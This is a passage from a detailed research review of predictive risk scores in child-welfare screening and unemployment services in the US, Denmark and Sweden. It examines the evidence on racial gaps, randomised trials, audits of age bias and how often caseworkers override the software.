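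Estimates of how much the gap changed after the launch still differ, and the study periods do not explain why. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall investigation gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again, so De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, should have captured the drop. Sample size may be part of the reason, since De-Arteaga and colleagues had 23,626 referrals and a narrowing of three points would fit within their margin of error. In their data, the mandatory flag seems to have raised investigations less for Black children than for others, which is consistent with the later study, but the estimate is too imprecise to be more than weak evidence.

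Rittenhouse and colleagues also found the strongest effect for mandatory flags, and the reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals. They conclude that the default plays an important role. In a trial elsewhere, however, *Better Together* (2025) found that a score without a default narrowed the gap among low-risk children. The flag may also have made staff decisions more alike. Among 29 screeners who handled calls both before and after the launch, those with the widest racial gaps moved closer to the rest. Experience seems to matter less, since Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that the difference between senior and junior screeners varied with the child's race.

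The county also paid for an evaluation by two Stanford researchers, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023). They compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the county had a tool, with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021, when it used a rebuilt model. Racial differences in the immediate decisions generally narrowed. Of the differences measured over the following 180 days, some narrowed and others widened.

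This evidence is weaker than the county suggests. More than three years separate the two periods, the second includes the pandemic, and the evaluators say they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes around it. In its 2024 summary, the county says the study found a 100 per cent reduction in the removal gap. The evaluators judge overall that the changes "generally narrowed but did not eliminate" racial differences in the longer-term outcomes.

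### The critics, the county and the tool's builders

Some of these researchers helped make the tool they studied. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built it under contract with the county. In 2023 they disclosed that they were still working with the county on other projects, though it had not commissioned their analysis. Chouldechova, who worked on the first version of the model, co-authored the De-Arteaga study, which found that the software alone would have produced a wider gap. Researchers with ties to the tool therefore did not all reach findings favorable to it. Their ties are still a reason for someone unconnected with the tool to repeat the Rittenhouse analysis, since it is the county's main evidence that the tool reduces racial gaps.

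In the investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, critics also say that the tool relies too heavily on data collected mostly about poor people. Stapleton told the reporters that "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families." His team's corrected data support his claim for investigations, since staff investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children before the launch and 50.2 per cent after it. In the De-Arteaga data, the rate for Black children fell by 6 points, but the rate for everyone else also fell.

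NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against needless child removals, argues that agencies should close the gap by treating Black families more like white families, "not the other way around". The objection has some force in Allegheny County, where the tool appeared to have raised the investigation rate for high-scoring referrals involving white children, according to a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Closing the gap that way does not help a Black family whom the county would have investigated anyway.

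Parents raised similar concerns in seven discussion groups that Stapleton and other colleagues held with 35 people, including attorneys, social workers and staff of non-profit organisations. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary, participants thought that such tools widen surveillance and perpetuate racism. They wanted families to have more say in whether agencies use the tools, and some would rather have given the money to families. The department replies that the concerns "did not appear justified", pointing out that nobody showed the participants the evidence of narrowing gaps and that some complaints were about the child-welfare system as a whole.

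That reply addresses the charge that the tool made disparities worse, which the before-and-after studies do little to support, but it doesn't address the complaint about surveillance. A parent who thinks the county investigates too many families has no reason to be reassured that it now investigates Black and white families at more similar rates.

Narrowing the gap this way is good for children only if the extra investigations help them, and the 2023 draft didn't claim that they do. The 2026 version tries to find out by counting mistakes. It treats a call as wrongly dropped if staff screened it out and the county then placed a child from the family in foster care within six months. Such calls fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of referrals for white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent for Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18 per cent for both groups.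 Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as evidence that both groups benefited.

The fall in wrongly dropped calls is the weaker half of that evidence. It has no comparison group, because staff never drop abuse reports. Removals within six months of an abuse report also fell over the period, from 5.8 to 4.3 per cent of reports for white children and from 10.7 to 8.6 per cent for Black children. If the county was removing fewer children overall, fewer dropped calls would have ended in a removal, even if staff had become no better at choosing which calls to drop.

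## Field trials of child-welfare scores in the western United States

Allegheny County introduced its score for all hotline calls at once, so researchers have had to estimate what staff would have done without it. Two Colorado counties instead chose at random when staff could see a score. In another western county, a software limitation hid the score in some meetings. These three counties used a 1-to-20 score much like Allegheny's, but none had a mandatory flag, so staff could ignore the score without asking permission.

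### A trial that followed children into hospital

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran one of the Colorado trials and report it in *Better Together*. In their county, one of the largest in the state, three or four teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to review the reports received since the last meeting. One member looked up records while another took notes, and the team talked until everyone agreed on whether to send an investigator. They sent one in about 30 per cent of cases.

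The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The software randomly assigned each family to a group the first time someone reported it, and the family stayed in that group for any later reports. For about half the families, a team member could look up the score after hearing the caller's report, before the team discussed the case. For the rest, the same screen showed no score and the note-taker wrote "No Score". The same pool of about 170 workers handled both groups, so the families with scores did not simply get better workers. Looking at the score was voluntary, but teams did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. The investigators who visited families could not see the score.

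The model used only past records, mainly the household's earlier contact with child protection, and by design excluded the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, so it gave them a summary with hardly any new facts.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records. They combined six counts into a "harm index": emergency and other urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency-room visits, visits related to substance use, confirmed maltreatment, and assaults or self-harm. Using hospital records avoids much of the selective labels problem, because a hospital records a broken arm whether or not the county investigated the family.

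The teams investigated the same share of families whether or not they could see the score, but children whose scores they could see had fewer injuries afterwards. The January 2025 version of the paper reports a 29 per cent fall in injury admissions. Its hospital results cover only the 3,431 children reported in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for at least eight months, and they had not planned that restriction in advance. The latest version, from February 2026, includes all 4,681 children and reports a fall of 21 per cent, from about 17 admissions per 100 children to about 13. The other five counts also fell, by 12 to 44 per cent. The trial detected no change in repeat hotline reports or removals from home, but it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

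### Better outcomes without agreement

An earlier draft reported that teams who could see the score investigated predicted high-risk families less often, and low-risk families more often, than they otherwise would have. Yet the children appeared to benefit, which suggested that staff were right to go against the score.

The latest version drops that result. Grimon and Mills now say that the shift was small and only marginally significant (p = 0.098). It came from 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where, according to the notes, workers never looked at the tool. Without those children, seeing the score barely changed how often teams investigated families at each level of risk.

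Teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring families at about the same rate, with or without the score. If the county had adopted a rule of investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, and teams had investigated 30 per cent at every score, their decisions would have matched the rule in 58 per cent of cases, the same as if they had chosen 30 per cent at random. A manager who saw only that figure would probably conclude that staff were ignoring the tool.

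Teams have good reasons to depart from a score like this one. As in Allegheny, state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. It also bars the county from investigating a family with a long history if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Within the previous year, the county had already investigated 30 per cent of the children with the top score, so another visit might have achieved little for them.

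Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summing up a family's history, which let teams concentrate on what the caller had just reported. Their best evidence comes from the children whom teams chose not to investigate. Because the software had divided families at random, and the county did not investigate these children, any difference in later harm should reflect which children the teams dropped. The children dropped by teams that could see the score came to less harm. The difference was largest among children with a score of 20. In that group, later harm was well above average for children dropped by teams that could not see the score, and only slightly above average for those dropped by teams that could.

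Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent otherwise. With the score available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

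This explanation is plausible, but the trial does not establish it. The changes in the notes are small. If the score had saved the teams work, their discussions might have become shorter, but they did not noticeably do so. The trial also did not show any team a meaningless number, so Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any score would have helped by reminding people to consider the family's history.

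The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the software had chosen which children to investigate, taking the 30 per cent with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favour the software, the children would probably have fared no better than they did with teams who could see the score. The software would also have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation. The evidence for a narrower racial gap among low-risk children is thin, because the trial included only 170 Black children and some groups in that comparison had as few as 23.

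### How much of the benefit to believe

The effect on the overall harm index is statistically significant by the usual tests, but none of the effects on its six components is significant at the 5 per cent level. The p-value for injuries is 0.068. The researchers also count about 20 fewer children in the worst 1 per cent of the index when teams had the score. If the two groups were equal in size, that means roughly 35 children without the score and 14 with it. Some of these children may be siblings, so a few families with repeated hospital visits could account for much of the result.

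The true effect is also probably smaller than the estimate. A fall of 3.4 injury admissions per 100 children is about 80 fewer admissions among the roughly 2,340 children whose scores teams could see. The teams investigated about 700 of those children, no more than they would have anyway, and investigators found injuries on perhaps 30 more of them than expected. If better-chosen visits prevented 80 admissions, each redirected visit must have been very effective. That is possible, because serious harm is concentrated in a few children.

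Other results have weakened as Grimon and Mills revised the paper. Earlier versions reported a highly significant reduction in the differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but that result came from an error in how they had used their statistical software. The estimated reductions are still large, at 50 to 80 per cent, but are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

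There are also reasons to think the benefit isn't just luck. The researchers registered the trial in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' experiments, in August 2020, before it began, which limited how freely they could choose their outcomes afterwards. For 11 per cent of the children whose scores teams were supposed to see, the tool was temporarily unavailable when the team looked, and those children fared about the same as the children without scores. If the families assigned a score had simply been luckier, these children should have done better too.

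The hospital data stop in June 2022, so even the first families in the trial were followed for only 20 months, less than the two years over which the score predicts removal. Harm fell by similar amounts among children who entered in the first three quarters of the trial, but not among those who entered in the last quarter. Children who entered late had less time to be injured, which may fully explain the difference. Longer follow-up would not settle whether it does, because the county began showing scores for every family when the trial ended.

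The tool's developers, Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand, were also involved in the trial. Their centre supplied the scores and the record of which families were in which group. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who built Allegheny's tool, led the wider research programme. But Grimon and Mills work elsewhere, a Princeton centre funded their project, and the developers did not have the hospital records when they built the model. The developers' involvement is a good reason for an outside team to repeat the trial, but it's hard to see how it could have changed the count of injuries.

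### Reading the score after the discussion

Douglas County, Colorado, began a year-long randomised trial of a similar tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide*. The county randomly assigned some screening teams to see the score and others to work without it. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who were independent of the developers, evaluated the tool.

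*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial found little effect. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families, and no less likely to drop low-risk ones. The researchers suggest that staff worried more about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit.

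The county also let the researchers film some meetings, and transcripts of 41 of them cover 207 reports. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to drop a report of physical abuse because key information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the other, the team had dropped a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation.

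Otherwise, staff did not let the score change their minds. If it matched their view, they took it as confirmation. If it fell in the middle, they found it useless, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When they disagreed with it, they looked for faults in the software. One team dropped a report with a score of 19 because the concerns in the family's record were old and the county had already investigated them. That decision may well have been right, but workers had some mistaken beliefs about the tool, such as that it counted parents' criminal records.

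The timing of the score may explain much of the difference between the two trials' results. Douglas County told its staff to discuss each report and reach an assessment before looking at the score, so the score could do little except confirm or contradict their view. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could still affect which questions they asked. If the benefit comes from better discussion, an agency that shows the score last loses most of it. However, nobody has tested the two orders against each other, and the counties also differed in how well staff knew the tool. Workers in the Grimon and Mills trial had contributed to the tool's design and knew what information it used, whereas some in Douglas County admitted that they had not read the training materials.

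The small effect doesn't show that the score was useless in Douglas County. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman studied which families the teams investigated and did not use hospital records. By that measure, the score in the Grimon and Mills trial would have looked just as ineffective. The transcripts suggest that the score rarely changed the discussion in Douglas County, but they come from the first months of the tool's use, and the staff knew researchers were filming them.

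### An effect that faded

The third county, which Haim and Vaithianathan describe only as a large one in the western United States, began using a score in December 2021. Its case-management system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In each meeting, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four reports. They could drop a report, send it for a formal investigation or choose a less intrusive family assessment. The score appeared in a colour from green to red, but the county did not tell staff how the colours should affect their decisions.

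Haim and Vaithianathan analyzed about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report. They conclude that having the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families and made little difference for high-risk ones. The effects were small and mostly came in the first months. Over time, staff looked up the score more often, but it seemed to affect their decisions less.

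This evidence is much weaker than the number of records suggests. The supervisor who led the meeting is known for only 22,804 of the records, and the main estimates use those or a subset of 6,845. In the estimate with the most controls, teams with access to the score investigated 3.7 percentage points fewer of the lowest-risk reports, but the margin of error includes zero. The same table implies that they investigated about 5 points more of the high-risk reports, which fits poorly with the conclusion that the score had no effect on those. Whether low-risk families were more likely to get the gentler assessment depends on the comparison used.

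Haim and Vaithianathan say that they compared how decisions changed after the launch in the mornings with how they changed in the afternoons. But they concede in their discussion of limitations that they could not make this comparison, because the county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which meetings before the launch took place in the morning. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was the same. That gap is in the opposite direction to the reduction they report, so their finding depends heavily on the comparison group and the statistical adjustments.

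The evidence for fading is weaker still. The paper describes the decline in words but gives no estimates for successive periods. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff either learned from the score or began to disregard it, and that the model may also have become less accurate. Caseworkers signed up for meetings as their schedules allowed, so someone who learned from the score in the morning could use that knowledge in the afternoon. If this happened, the difference between morning and afternoon would shrink because the score's influence had spread. The researchers think staff used the tool too little to learn much from it, which makes it more likely that they had begun to disregard it. In the Grimon and Mills trial, the benefit showed no sign of fading over the first three quarters, though the estimates for each quarter are imprecise.

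Haim and Vaithianathan infer that a score that staff can ignore may lose its influence unless the agency attaches a rule to it. They suggest presuming an investigation for every high-scoring family unless the team gives reasons against it, much as Allegheny does. The Colorado hospital data cast some doubt on whether this would help. Among high-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate after seeing the score, later harm was close to the average for all children in the trial. A presumption would therefore send investigators mostly to families the teams had been right not to investigate.

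## Denmark: predictions of unemployment and child neglect

From 2015 Denmark's national labour agency predicted which jobseekers would stay unemployed for a long time, and in 2018 two municipalities began testing a risk score for reports about children. Neither tool set a default or told caseworkers what to decide, so strictly speaking caseworkers had nothing to override. Researchers have instead studied whether caseworkers acted differently after seeing a prediction, and what caseworkers know that software cannot use.

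### A warning to jobseekers

People who lose their job in Denmark register on the labour agency's website to claim unemployment benefit. The site invites them to fill in a voluntary 12-question survey before they first meet a caseworker. Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen (2024), in *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling*, studied the period from July 2015 to August 2017, when about 40 per cent of new claimants answered the survey and the agency's software scored them.

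The software combined their answers with official records of their age, ethnic origin, education, past work and past benefits. A decision tree, which is a fixed sequence of questions, then sorted people by whether they were at high risk of staying unemployed for 26 weeks or more. Everyone who finished the survey saw a thank-you message. High-risk jobseekers also read that people like them had found it harder than other claimants to get work, and that they should plan their next steps with their caseworker. The agency gave the caseworker the risk label too.

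The agency wanted to correct job seekers' over-optimism, which was common. In a group that received no warning, 2 per cent expected to need more than six months to find a job, but 40 per cent were still without one after six months.

Harmon and colleagues measured the warning's effect using the tree's age limits. For example, the tree labelled a woman with a health education and no job in the previous year as high risk only if she was over 29. Jobseekers just above and just below such a limit should be alike except for the warning. After 26 weeks, those just above it were 6.8 percentage points less likely to be on unemployment benefit, compared with an average of about 43 per cent. But they had not all found work, and the effects differed by age and sex, as the table shows in percentage points.

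| Group | On unemployment benefit after 26 weeks | On unemployment benefit after 52 weeks | Other changes after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in their late twenties | −29.7 | −17.9 | Education benefits +6.8 |
| Women in their late twenties | −4.6 (not significant) | +4.6 (not significant) | Parental leave +5.9; neither job nor benefits +9.5 |
| Men in their mid-fifties | −1.9 (not significant) | −2.4 (not significant) | Sickness benefit +3.5 (significant only at the 10 per cent level) |
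| Women in their mid-fifties | −8.9 | −2.1 (not significant) | Paid work +5.3 (not significant) |

Harmon and colleagues conclude that the warning led some people to search harder and discouraged others from searching at all. The overall effect at 26 weeks looks reliable, but the results for individual groups are less certain. The estimate for young men is based on only 454 people. Nearly all the young women who went on parental leave were already expecting a child when they answered the survey, and pregnancy happened to be more common just above the age limit than just below it. The researchers adjusted for this, but the imbalance still makes discouragement a less certain explanation. They also describe the effects as persistent, although the one for older women had mostly disappeared after a year.

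Caseworkers seem to have had little to do with this effect. Harmon and colleagues found no sign that the label changed two things caseworkers control: how often they met the jobseeker and whether they assigned a training or work programme. In a 2021 review by the agency, most caseworkers said that the prediction did not influence their advice. Caseworkers could still have said something different in the same number of meetings, so this evidence does not rule out some influence. But it suggests that the software changed jobseekers' behaviour directly, and that the caseworkers who were supposed to interpret its prediction mostly ignored it.

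Harmon and colleagues give no override rate, and there appears to be no published Danish figure like those for Swedish employment officers. Such a rate would be hard to define, since the "high risk" label did not recommend any action.

Harmon and colleagues do not discuss the tool's legal basis, but the tree in their appendix raises a question of discrimination. The tree labelled a 40-year-old of Danish origin who had worked in a shop during the previous year and claimed almost no benefits low risk. It labelled a 40-year-old with the same history high risk if he was an immigrant from a non-Western country or the child of one. *Risiko for diskrimination i det offentliges brug af profileringsmodeller*, a briefing by Denmark's national human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, defines direct discrimination as treating someone worse than a person in a comparable situation because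 of a characteristic such as ethnicity or age. Whether the high-risk label was worse treatment is arguable, because if the warning helped people find work, those who did not get it may have been worse off.

In *Klare rammer for det offentliges brug af profileringsmodeller*, the Institut for Menneskerettigheder asks the Ministry of Justice to issue guidance on profiling models and to require agencies to assess a model's effects on people's rights early on and at intervals afterwards. The labour agency revised its model after August 2017 and abolished the risk assessment in March 2022.

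### What caseworkers leave out of the record

*We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports fieldwork on how caseworkers at a Danish job centre classify people on welfare benefits. Harmon and colleagues studied a different group, insured jobseekers, so this fieldwork is evidence about how caseworkers use discretion but not about how they used the agency's prediction.

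Under the law, caseworkers classified a claimant as either "ready to work" or "ready for activation measures", meaning that she needed help before she could take a job. Many people fitted neither category because they were too ill for an ordinary job but could not document that they would never be able to work.

Caseworkers therefore divided the activation group themselves into "light" claimants, who might manage a part-time job or become ready to work with the right support, and "heavy" claimants, whose medical conditions, behaviour and other signs made work seem unrealistic. They used this distinction to process cases, but everyone in the group had the same code, 2.3, in the official record.

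Petersen and colleagues found that caseworkers chose, for moral reasons, not to write down labels such as "heavy", although they could have. These labels are judgments about a person's character, which caseworkers reach through discussion and for a particular situation. One caseworker said that "heavy" "really doesn't sound very nice". Their caution is reasonable, because a label in a file can outlast the circumstances that prompted it. Petersen and colleagues cite the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that people come to resemble the categories others put them in.

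Staff at this job centre deliberately left some of what they knew out of the database, whereas earlier sections treated such gaps as incidental. Better software would not recover this knowledge. A model trained on these records would treat a light claimant and a heavy one alike unless their files differed in some other way.

When caseworkers keep an unkind label out of a file, they also remove evidence that would expose favouritism. Suppose software gives two claimants with the code 2.3 the same chance of finding work, and the caseworker sends one on a work placement and excuses the other. In the files, the two might look identical to an auditor, who could not tell whether the caseworker had a sound view of the second claimant's health or simply liked him better.

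Discretion at the job centre is also less individual than the records suggest. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop in autumn 2019 with about 35 caseworkers from different public services, and later interviewed five who specialised in job placement. To prepare for a meeting, a caseworker has to assemble colleagues' notes, letters from unions and doctors' reports, and depends on the quality of other people's documentation. Caseworkers continually negotiate what the documents mean, but the system records the decision as one person's. An override rate for each caseworker would therefore attribute to individuals judgments that several people had shaped.

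These caseworkers struggled to understand the agency's unemployment prediction, and neither they nor the jobseekers saw much value in it. The caseworkers did think AI could help them persuade managers that a case needed extra resources, or justify to a jobseeker the programme they were assigning. But a caseworker who uses a prediction this way will cite it when it supports her and probably leave it out otherwise. The file would then seem to show her agreeing with the software, even though she had made up her mind without it.

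### A score for reports of concern

Danish municipalities have to assess every report of concern about a child within 24 hours. In 2019 they received about 138,000 reports on 79,000 children, roughly 6 per cent of all children in the country, according to Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*. Several municipalities and research groups thought software could help.

The best-known plan was to flag vulnerable children in Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, by combining records about their families. It never went into full use. Ratner and Schrøder, in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, studied all four Danish attempts to build such models and found that the organisations behind them had cancelled, paused or substantially changed every one. Ratner and Jørgensen attribute the closures to a lack of legal authority and poor precision. The projects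 that continued could not test their models on real cases.

One of the surviving projects was Beslutningsstøtten, or "Decision Support". Researchers at VIA University College and at TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, a child-research centre at Aarhus University, developed it with the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring and modelled it on Allegheny County's score. They used records of about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. The software estimated the chance that, within six months of a report, the child would go into care, the family would receive preventive help, or the authorities would receive a severe new report. A severe report was one about physical or sexual abuse, a parent's substance abuse or a crime committed by the child.

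The first version was a simple formula with nine inputs: the child's age, recent reports, three types of allegation, and earlier placements and other interventions. The software converted the result to a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of cases at each score, and displayed it on a scale from green to red. Cases with a predicted value of about 0.24 or more scored 10. If that value is read as a rough probability, a child with a one-in-four chance of any of the predicted events could get the highest score. A caseworker who saw a red 10 might easily have assumed the risk was much higher.

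The developers did not tie any action to the score. TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Bilag C til konsekvensanalysen*, an appendix to the project's impact assessment, says staff may use the score only to support a decision. The centre's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023), which describes the follow-up project, advises against fixed rules because the caseworker will always have more information than the software.

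### The pilot: 208 cases and a 21 per cent change

The pilot ran from November 2018 to February 2019 and covered 208 cases. Caseworkers gave each child a risk score from 1 to 10, then saw the software's score and could change their own. Clara Siboni Lund, a member of the research team, observed and interviewed the caseworkers and described the results in the Danish social-work journal Uden for nummer (2019). Hansen and colleagues, who cite her article, report that caseworkers changed their score in 21 per cent of cases, or about 44 of the 208.

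The 21 per cent measures how often caseworkers changed their answer after seeing the score, which the Allegheny studies could not observe. The other 79 per cent is not an override rate, because it includes every case in which the caseworker and the software agreed from the start, and Hansen and colleagues do not report how many there were.

But according to the project description, the caseworkers used the score only after they had finished handling the case in the ordinary way, so it had no effect on any real decision. People may revise a number on a research form more readily than a decision they will have to defend, or they may not bother to revise it. Apparently no comparison group reconsidered its answers without seeing a score, so the score may not have caused all of the changes.

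Some disagreement also came from how the software and the caseworkers used the scale. The software spread cases evenly from 1 to 10, at least in the data its developers used. Caseworkers put about half of all children at 5, 6 or 7 and rarely used either end. Even if both had ranked the children in the same order, their scores would often have differed.

Two cases show how differently a caseworker could respond to the software's score. In one, someone had reported a 16-year-old for committing a crime. The caseworker's score was 4 and the software's was 10, and she raised hers to 8. The other concerned suspected neglect of a two-year-old. The caseworker's score was 9 and the software's was 1, and she kept her 9. Nobody has published what happened to either child, so we can't tell whether these were good judgments. But there was good reason to distrust the software in both cases, because the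 child's age had a large effect on its score.

### The audit and the age effect

Hansen and colleagues obtained the formula through a freedom of information request. The developers declined to share their code and evaluation results, and privacy rules prevented access to the training data. The auditors therefore tested the formula on hypothetical children, changing one fact at a time.

Age affected the prediction more than almost any other factor. By the published weights, a report of physical or sexual abuse raises the prediction by about as much as being 13 years older. A 17-year-old who has never been reported scores 8, the same as a one-year-old in an abuse report. A newborn whose parents have a reported substance-abuse problem scores 6. The formula gives any 16-year-old at least a 7, so age alone accounted for much of the 10 that led a caseworker to double the score she had given.

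The comparison with an unreported 17-year-old is somewhat artificial, because caseworkers would use the tool only when a report arrived. The case of the real two-year-old is stronger evidence. Hansen and colleagues calculated that the software could have given this child a 1 only if every input except age was zero. This suggests that the software did not count the report under assessment as a recent report, although the auditors counted it in their simulations. Without that report, the formula gives the newborn a 4 instead of a 6, so the invented cases may understate how low the software scored young children.

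The developers' choice of outcomes probably explains part of the age effect. A two-year-old cannot commit a crime, and the authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them in care. Hansen and colleagues add that small children often cannot tell anyone about abuse. The formula may have been accurate in rating teenagers as more likely to experience the chosen outcomes, yet a poor guide to which child was in danger. Like Allegheny's staff, caseworkers in the pilot distinguished a child's current safety from the long-run risk, and they did not think one score could cover both.

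In routine use, the score could also have made its own predictions come true, a risk that Allegheny's developers tried to avoid. The model counted placing a child in care and offering the family help as signs of maltreatment, but Danish caseworkers make both decisions, and a high score could have influenced them. The pilot could not have had this effect because caseworkers had already dealt with the cases.

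Some of the audit's technical criticism is less convincing. The developers put their variables on a common scale before separating the training data from the test data, which lets a little information leak between them. Hansen and colleagues warn that similar flaws have considerably inflated measured accuracy in other studies. With 120,000 reports, though, the averages used for scaling would have been almost the same either way, so this leak probably mattered very little, and the age effect does not depend on it.

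The developers do not appear to have published a direct reply to the audit. The closest thing to one is their project description of August 2023, which came out before the audit was published. By then they had a new version that predicted only whether a child would go into care within a year, and they wrote that they had adjusted its score to be neutral with respect to age. A score of 10 meant that the child was in the highest-risk tenth of reported children in the same age group. Hansen and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether the new version dealt with age discrimination, although they cited the document that describes the adjustment. Nobody outside the project seems to have checked whether the adjustment works.

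Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling*, discuss the ethics of the project. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, develop risk models from Danish records of past cases. A study of past cases can test how well a model ranks children, but not what caseworkers would do with the ranking.

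### Why nobody tested it on real cases

The team had planned a second pilot and then a randomised trial, which might have shown whether caseworkers made better decisions with the score. In June 2022 it dropped both (TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, *Baggrund for juridiske analyser*, 2022). The reason was a legal objection unrelated to how much weight caseworkers gave the score.

TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022), a note on the change of plan, reports that independent legal experts doubted the software could lawfully retrieve the same fixed set of information about a family each time a caseworker ran it. Nobody would first consider whether each piece of information was relevant to that child's case, so in a minor case the authorities might collect more than they needed. Leaving the final decision to a caseworker would not solve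 this, because the software would retrieve the information before she decided anything.

The law firm Poul Schmith, which advises the Danish government, disagreed and thought the tool needed no changes. But it warned that it could not be certain, because the critics had not yet put any specific objections in writing. The project team decided to be cautious. It was also short of time, because it believed it had to finish testing before a new children's act took effect, which it expected in April 2023.

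Hansen and colleagues infer from the pilot's documents that nobody told parents or children about the score or let them opt out. According to the documents, the tool would be unusable if caseworkers had to ask for consent, and the law requires them to assess the report anyway.

After June 2022 the team turned to fictional cases in what it called a sandbox experiment, and in April 2024 it presented *Lessons learned from a sandbox experiment* at a European social-work conference. The project ended that December. In a sandbox, caseworkers can say whether they find a score useful, but they don't face a worried parent or have to answer for a decision. How often Danish caseworkers would follow such a score in a live case is still unknown.

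## Sweden and Poland: employment officers and jobseeker profiling

The employment services of Sweden and Poland, unlike Denmark's, used software that proposed what kind of help each jobseeker should get. Swedish officers departed from the proposal in 13.5 per cent of cases in 2022, while Polish officers changed fewer than 4 per cent. Both figures partly reflect how the agencies recorded decisions.

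### How Swedish officers get their cases

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 officers at the central offices of the Swedish Public Employment Service. Newly unemployed people register online and book a time for a remote meeting, but they do not choose their officer, and the agency assigns officers in no systematic order. Jobseekers' characteristics strongly predicted their scores but were almost unrelated to how often their officer overrode the software. Officers' results are therefore easier to compare with one another than those of Allegheny's screeners, who may not have handled similar calls.

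The study leaves out people under 25, anyone handled by a local office, and people the agency sent to special programmes after long unemployment. The remaining jobseekers had better prospects than the average client.

The software uses 26 facts, including the jobseeker's age, education, country of birth, past unemployment and the income level of their postcode area. It adds the predicted chance of a full-time job within six months to the predicted chance of a part-time one. The agency reports that this version classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random guessing. In a manual check, agency staff found that 20 to 25 per cent of case files mentioned a job or a course of study that was missing from the outcome data.

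Officers never see the score. The screen shows one of three categories:

- independent search, in which people look for work mostly on their own;
- job search assistance, meaning coaching from a private company;
- intensive support, such as training, a language course or an assessment at a local office.

For most people, a score of 0.2 separated independent search from a programme, so an officer could not tell a jobseeker who scored 0.21 from one who scored 0.9. The threshold rose for people who had been unemployed for more than about six months.

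Officers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the software's advice, and the data contain no such case. They had to give a reason for keeping someone out when the software recommended the assistance. They could override any other recommendation without approval.

### What the 13.5 per cent contains

The average combines two very different rates.

| Software recommended | Decisions | Override rate |
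|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| A programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |
| All | 130,705 | 13.5% |

The software recommended independent search for 91 per cent of people, so an officer who sent everyone to search alone without reading its recommendations would have had an override rate of about 9 per cent and seemed more compliant than her colleagues.

The 53.7 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the agency's data do not record officers' decisions and Rambjer had to infer them. If the software recommended intensive support and the person did not start a programme within three months, Rambjer generally counted the case as an override. But the officer may have agreed with the software, and the jobseeker may then have found work, fallen ill or waited for a place. The figure therefore partly measures how many people did not start a programme.

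Overrides of job search assistance are better documented, because the officer had to record a reason. According to Rambjer's appendix, officers sent about 40 per cent of people recommended this assistance to independent search instead, compared with more than 70 per cent of those recommended intensive support. Forty per cent is still a high rate, but many of these overrides involved little judgment. The most common reason was that the person already had some work or would soon start a job. Others sat on a company's board or were getting help from a body that employers and unions run for laid-off staff. The agency's guidelines exclude all of these people from programmes, and the software apparently did not account for this.

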